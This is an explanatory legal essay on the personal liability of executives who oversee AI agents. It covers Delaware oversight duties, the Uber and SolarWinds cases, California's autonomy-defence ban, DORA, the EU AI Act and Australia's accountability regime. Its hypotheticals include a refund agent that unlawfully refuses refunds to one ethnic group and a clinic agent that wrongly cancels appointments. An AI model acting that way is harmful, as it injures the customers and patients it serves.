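Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the Court of Chancery hears disputes about what directors and officers (senior managers) owe the company. The court recognised directors' duty of oversight in the Caremark case in 1996, and in January 2023 it held that officers have a duty of oversight too.

*In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) concerned David Fairhurst, the global chief people officer of McDonald's. Shareholders accused him of letting a culture of sexual harassment develop and of harassing employees himself. The judge, Laster, reasoned that officers owe the same duties as directors, and that a board can't oversee a company unless its officers collect information and pass on warnings.

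An officer's duty normally covers only that officer's own area. A chief financial officer, for example, has to make a good-faith effort to set up financial reporting systems, but a head of sales does not. By the same logic, a technology executive who runs the platform for a company's agents would need some way of learning when the agents go wrong. But an officer with credible information that the company is breaking the law cannot dismiss it as outside their area.

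A claimant can argue that the officer consciously failed to make a good-faith effort to set up an information system, or knew of "red flags" and consciously ignored them. Both arguments require proof of bad faith. Even gross negligence, which in Delaware means something close to recklessness, is not enough.

Suppose the online shop were a Delaware company. If its technology executive monitored the refund agent but set the hourly cap too high, that would be a mistake rather than bad faith. A claimant would have a much better case if the executive had read six weekly reports showing that the agent was unlawfully refusing refunds to one ethnic group, told nobody and left it running.

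Delaware law might treat approving a dangerous launch of an AI agent differently from failing to monitor the agent afterwards. Laster suggested that a 2022 change to the law could be read as preserving claims against officers for grossly negligent actions, while claims over failures of oversight still require bad faith.

### Why these claims usually fail

The claim against Fairhurst lasted another five weeks. It belonged to McDonald's, so the shareholders had to ask the board to sue him or show that asking would be futile. They argued that nine directors could not decide impartially because they faced closely related claims. The court then dismissed the claims against the directors, which removed that argument. Laster (2023), in *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*, dismissed the claim against Fairhurst as well. No court decided whether the accusations were true.

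Neither a board suing its own former executive nor a bankruptcy trustee faces this obstacle, but both still have to prove bad faith. When Segway sued its former president directly, the court refused to apply a lower standard to officers and called oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Court Reiterates High Standard Oversight Claims*.

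In a 2025 case about the drug company Teligent, the court let claims proceed past the first stage against the chief executive and chief scientific officer, who had allegedly failed to tell the board about known regulatory problems. It dismissed the claims against the finance chief because compliance with drug regulations was not a core part of that job, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. A company's chart of who decides what about an AI agent could therefore become evidence of which executive was responsible for the agent.

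In August 2026 the court dismissed claims against 25 current and former Boeing directors and officers. A panel had come off one of the company's planes in flight because four bolts were missing, and the board had been receiving reports of manufacturing problems for years. Yim, Cohen and Weiden explain in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that the court took those reports as possible evidence that the monitoring system was working. A warning counts as a red flag only if the board saw it, it showed a clear need to act, and it concerned misconduct similar to what caused the harm.

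Yim and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 case about Regions Bank. The court in that case inferred possible bad faith because the board had allegedly taken a year and a half to end an unlawful practice while it looked for ways to replace the revenue. An executive who keeps a profitable agent running after learning that it breaks the law would take a similar risk.

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026), so it is unclear exactly how those courts will apply these rules to agents.

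### Uber and SolarWinds

In November 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber passengers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was already investigating Uber's data security. Joseph Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, did not report the theft to the FTC. Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up* (2025) describes how Uber paid the hackers, treated the payment as a "bug bounty" (the reward companies offer to people who report security flaws), and had them sign nondisclosure agreements.

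A new chief executive told the FTC a year later and fired Sullivan. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing justice and of misprision of a felony, which means concealing a serious crime. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*). An appeals court upheld the conviction in *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025). The case ended on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026).

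Uber avoided prosecution by agreeing to help prosecute Sullivan, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber Settles 2016 Hacking Case With DoJ*, although it had earlier paid $148 million to settle with the states. After a serious incident, an executive's interests can differ sharply from the company's, so an executive who may be under investigation needs their own lawyer.

Sullivan's crimes were in covering up the breach. If he had told the FTC promptly, he would not have committed these offences, though Uber would still have had weak security and 57 million people to answer to. The appeals court stressed "the importance of transparency even in failure situations" (quoted in Swift, 2025, *Former Uber security chief Sullivan's conviction affirmed by US appeals court*).

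The SolarWinds case was civil and ended without a penalty. Hackers had used the company's software to reach its customers in an attack discovered in 2020. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown. It alleged that the company's security was poor and that its statements about security were misleading.

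In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, including the claim that weak cybersecurity was a failure of accounting controls. A narrow set of fraud claims about security disclosures survived, including against Brown, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). The SEC dropped those claims on 20 November 2025 and cannot bring them again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes this as an exercise of discretion, so the dismissal doesn't establish that the disclosures were accurate or that the SEC won't bring similar claims against another security chief.

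An executive could make a similar mistake about an agent. Suppose the shop were listed in New York and told investors that staff approve every refund, when they approve only the largest 5%. If the agent then paid out £40,000 in error, the weak control would be a management problem, but the false statement could be securities fraud if it mattered to investors and whoever made it knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The technology executive should check what the company says publicly about its agents, because the people who write such statements may not know how the approval threshold works.

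### California's ban on the autonomy defence

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants in civil cases from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. The law applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant, so it covers both a company that rents an agent and the company that built the model.

If a clinic's AI agent cancels an appointment by mistake and the patient becomes more ill, the clinic cannot defend itself by saying that the agent made the decision. It can still argue that the delay made no difference to the illness, or that the clinic could not reasonably have foreseen the cancellation. It can also present evidence that the software supplier was partly to blame.

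The patient would still normally have to show that the clinic was careless, perhaps because it let the agent cancel appointments without any check. The section doesn't make companies automatically liable for whatever their agents do, and it creates no new right to sue. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". California already held people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, according to the state legislature's analysis of *AB 316* (2025).

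Courts will have to distinguish the banned defence, that the agent acted by itself, from the argument that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Both may rest on the same facts, but the second depends on what a reasonable clinic would have expected, so the clinic's testing and incident records become important. If its log shows 12 wrongful cancellations in the previous month, that argument will probably fail. Keeping no log wouldn't help much either, because the test is what the clinic should have known.

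The section doesn't mention executives. A patient who sued the clinic's CIO personally would need to show that the CIO's own conduct was wrongful. The patient would usually do better to sue the clinic, which has more money and is responsible for its employees' work.

### DORA and the management body

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to financial firms since 17 January 2025. Article 5 gives "ultimate responsibility" for managing technology risk to the firm's management body, which usually means its board and, in some countries, its top executives. This body must approve and oversee the arrangements for managing that risk, and it is responsible for putting them into practice. Its members must keep their knowledge of the subject up to date, including through regular training.

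A CIO shares this responsibility only if they sit on the management body, although the body will rely on a CIO who reports to it to do much of the work. Most firms must also give oversight of technology risk to a control function with enough independence, so the CIO who runs an agent should not be the only person checking it. The firm remains fully responsible when a supplier provides the agent.

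Personal penalties vary by country. Article 50 requires member states to let regulators act against members of the management body and other individuals responsible for a breach under national law. A bank's CIO could therefore face different personal penalties in Germany and Spain for the same conduct.

### The AI Act's duties for companies that use high-risk systems

The AI Act calls a company that uses an AI system under its own authority a "deployer". If the shop rents an agent to shortlist job applicants, which is normally a high-risk use, Article 26 requires the shop to follow the supplier's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Assigning oversight to a junior recruiter who isn't allowed to overrule the shortlist would not meet that requirement.

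The provider must design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Article 14 also mentions automation bias. But the deployer chooses who oversees the system and how many applications they have to read in an hour, and the experiments on approval suggest that these choices matter a great deal.

The shop must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider. It must keep the automatically generated logs that it controls for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months may be too short in practice, because a court case can take years.

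These duties take effect for recruitment on 2 December 2027, along with the Act's other high-risk rules. A company that breaks the deployer rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. The shop's technology executive is not the deployer and would not pay that fine, but the board may well ask who was responsible if the logs were not kept long enough.

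A company can also take on the provider's heavier duties unintentionally. If it buys a general-purpose agent that was not designed for recruitment and uses it to rank applicants, Article 25 can make the company the provider. The technology executive's staff should therefore recheck an agent's legal classification whenever a department gives it a new task.

### Australia's named technology executive

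Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has covered banks since March 2024, and insurers and pension trustees since March 2025. Each company must register its accountable persons with two regulators. They include the senior executive in charge of information management, which covers technology systems. By contrast, a CTO may hold no regulated function under the UK regime.

The company must make sure that each of its important areas has an accountable person. That person must act with honesty, integrity and due skill, care and diligence, deal openly with the regulators, and take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to the company's financial soundness and material breaches of certain financial laws. Reasonable steps include suitable controls, safeguards against inappropriate delegation, and procedures for finding and fixing problems. As in the UK, the test is what the executive did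 rather than whether harm occurred, but Australia relies more on pay and disqualification than on personal fines.

Companies must generally defer at least 40% of an accountable person's variable pay for four years, and reduce it if that person fails in these duties. An executive with a bonus of A$200,000 would have at least A$80,000 held back, and a fault in an agent launched this year could still cost them some of it three years from now. The regulators can also disqualify the executive. The law imposes no fine for failing in these personal duties, but someone who helps the company break its own obligations can face a civil penalty.

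### Company indemnities and insurance

An executive who is sued will first ask the company to pay. Section 145 of Delaware's company law lets a company cover an officer's legal costs, settlements and judgments in a suit by outsiders, provided the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct served, or at least did not oppose, the company's interests. If the suit is on the company's own behalf, as in an oversight claim, the company can generally cover only legal costs. An officer who loses an oversight claim has by definition acted in bad faith, and so does not meet the good-faith condition for indemnity.

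Directors' and officers' insurance fills part of this gap. One part of a typical policy pays executives directly when the company cannot, for instance because it is bankrupt. Most policies exclude deliberate fraud and crime, but usually only after a final judgment, so they may pay for a defence until then. UK financial regulators bar firms from paying a manager's fine or insuring against it, so an executive fined like TSB's former CIO has to pay personally.

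Many directors' and officers' insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover a claim that an executive oversaw an agent badly as they would any other alleged management mistake. Some insurers have started to exclude AI-related claims. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' and officers' policies, among others. It is broad enough to remove cover for claims based on a company's use of AI or its inadequate internal AI policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for US insurers, also produced exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Those apply to general liability policies, which mainly protect the company against claims for injury and damage.

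An AI exclusion can affect agents the company launched years ago. Directors' and officers' policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, whenever the mistake happened. Suppose the shop launches an agent in 2026 under a policy that doesn't mention AI, renews in 2027 with an AI exclusion, and faces a claim in 2028. The executive may have no cover, even though the 2026 policy would have paid if the claim had come before the renewal.

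The technology executive should therefore read the insurance policy's AI terms and its definition of AI before each renewal. If the definition includes any software that infers outputs from data, an ordinary fraud filter might trigger the exclusion. The executive can ask for an exception that preserves cover for individuals' legal costs, and for cover that continues after the executive leaves the company.

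### Does personal liability improve control?

Personal liability gives an executive a reason to resist a bad launch, as Mills argued, and an argument to use with a chief executive who is pressing for one. Laster noted that officers work full-time, know more about their areas than directors do and earn far more for the work, which supports holding them to a stricter standard. He still chose the standard that gives officers more protection. Delaware courts worry that hindsight will influence judges, that one person could be liable for a sum far out of proportion to their pay, and that capable people will refuse the job.

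Security chiefs worry that regulators will use internal risk assessments against them. During the SolarWinds case, industry leaders feared that the SEC would "weaponize" honest assessments and so discourage people from recording weaknesses, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. If an engineer writes that an agent's cap doesn't work, the note helps the company repair it, but a claimant could use the note as evidence if nobody does. An executive worried about this might prefer not to have such warnings in writing.

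The Boeing decision offers some reassurance, since the court was concerned that treating every safety report as a red flag would turn good reporting into evidence of disloyalty. But it also shows how much a well-documented process can protect people when the results are poor. Boeing's committees met regularly and discussed safety at length, yet some of the problems they tracked did not meaningfully improve. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises companies, calls a documented good-faith effort a "bulwark" against liability, so an executive could reasonably conclude that documenting safety discussions matters more than fixing the problems.

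There is little direct evidence on which effect is larger. Liability for concealment seems the easiest to defend, because an executive can always avoid it by telling the truth and cannot avoid it by producing extra paperwork. Liability for failing to take reasonable steps is more likely to produce both better controls and more documents, so a regulator has to check whether the documents changed anything. The shop's record of the August breach of the hourly cap led engineers to repair the payment system within two days. A 40-page risk assessment that nobody acted on would not have helped customers, and might have harmed the executive who signed it by proving that they knew about the fault.
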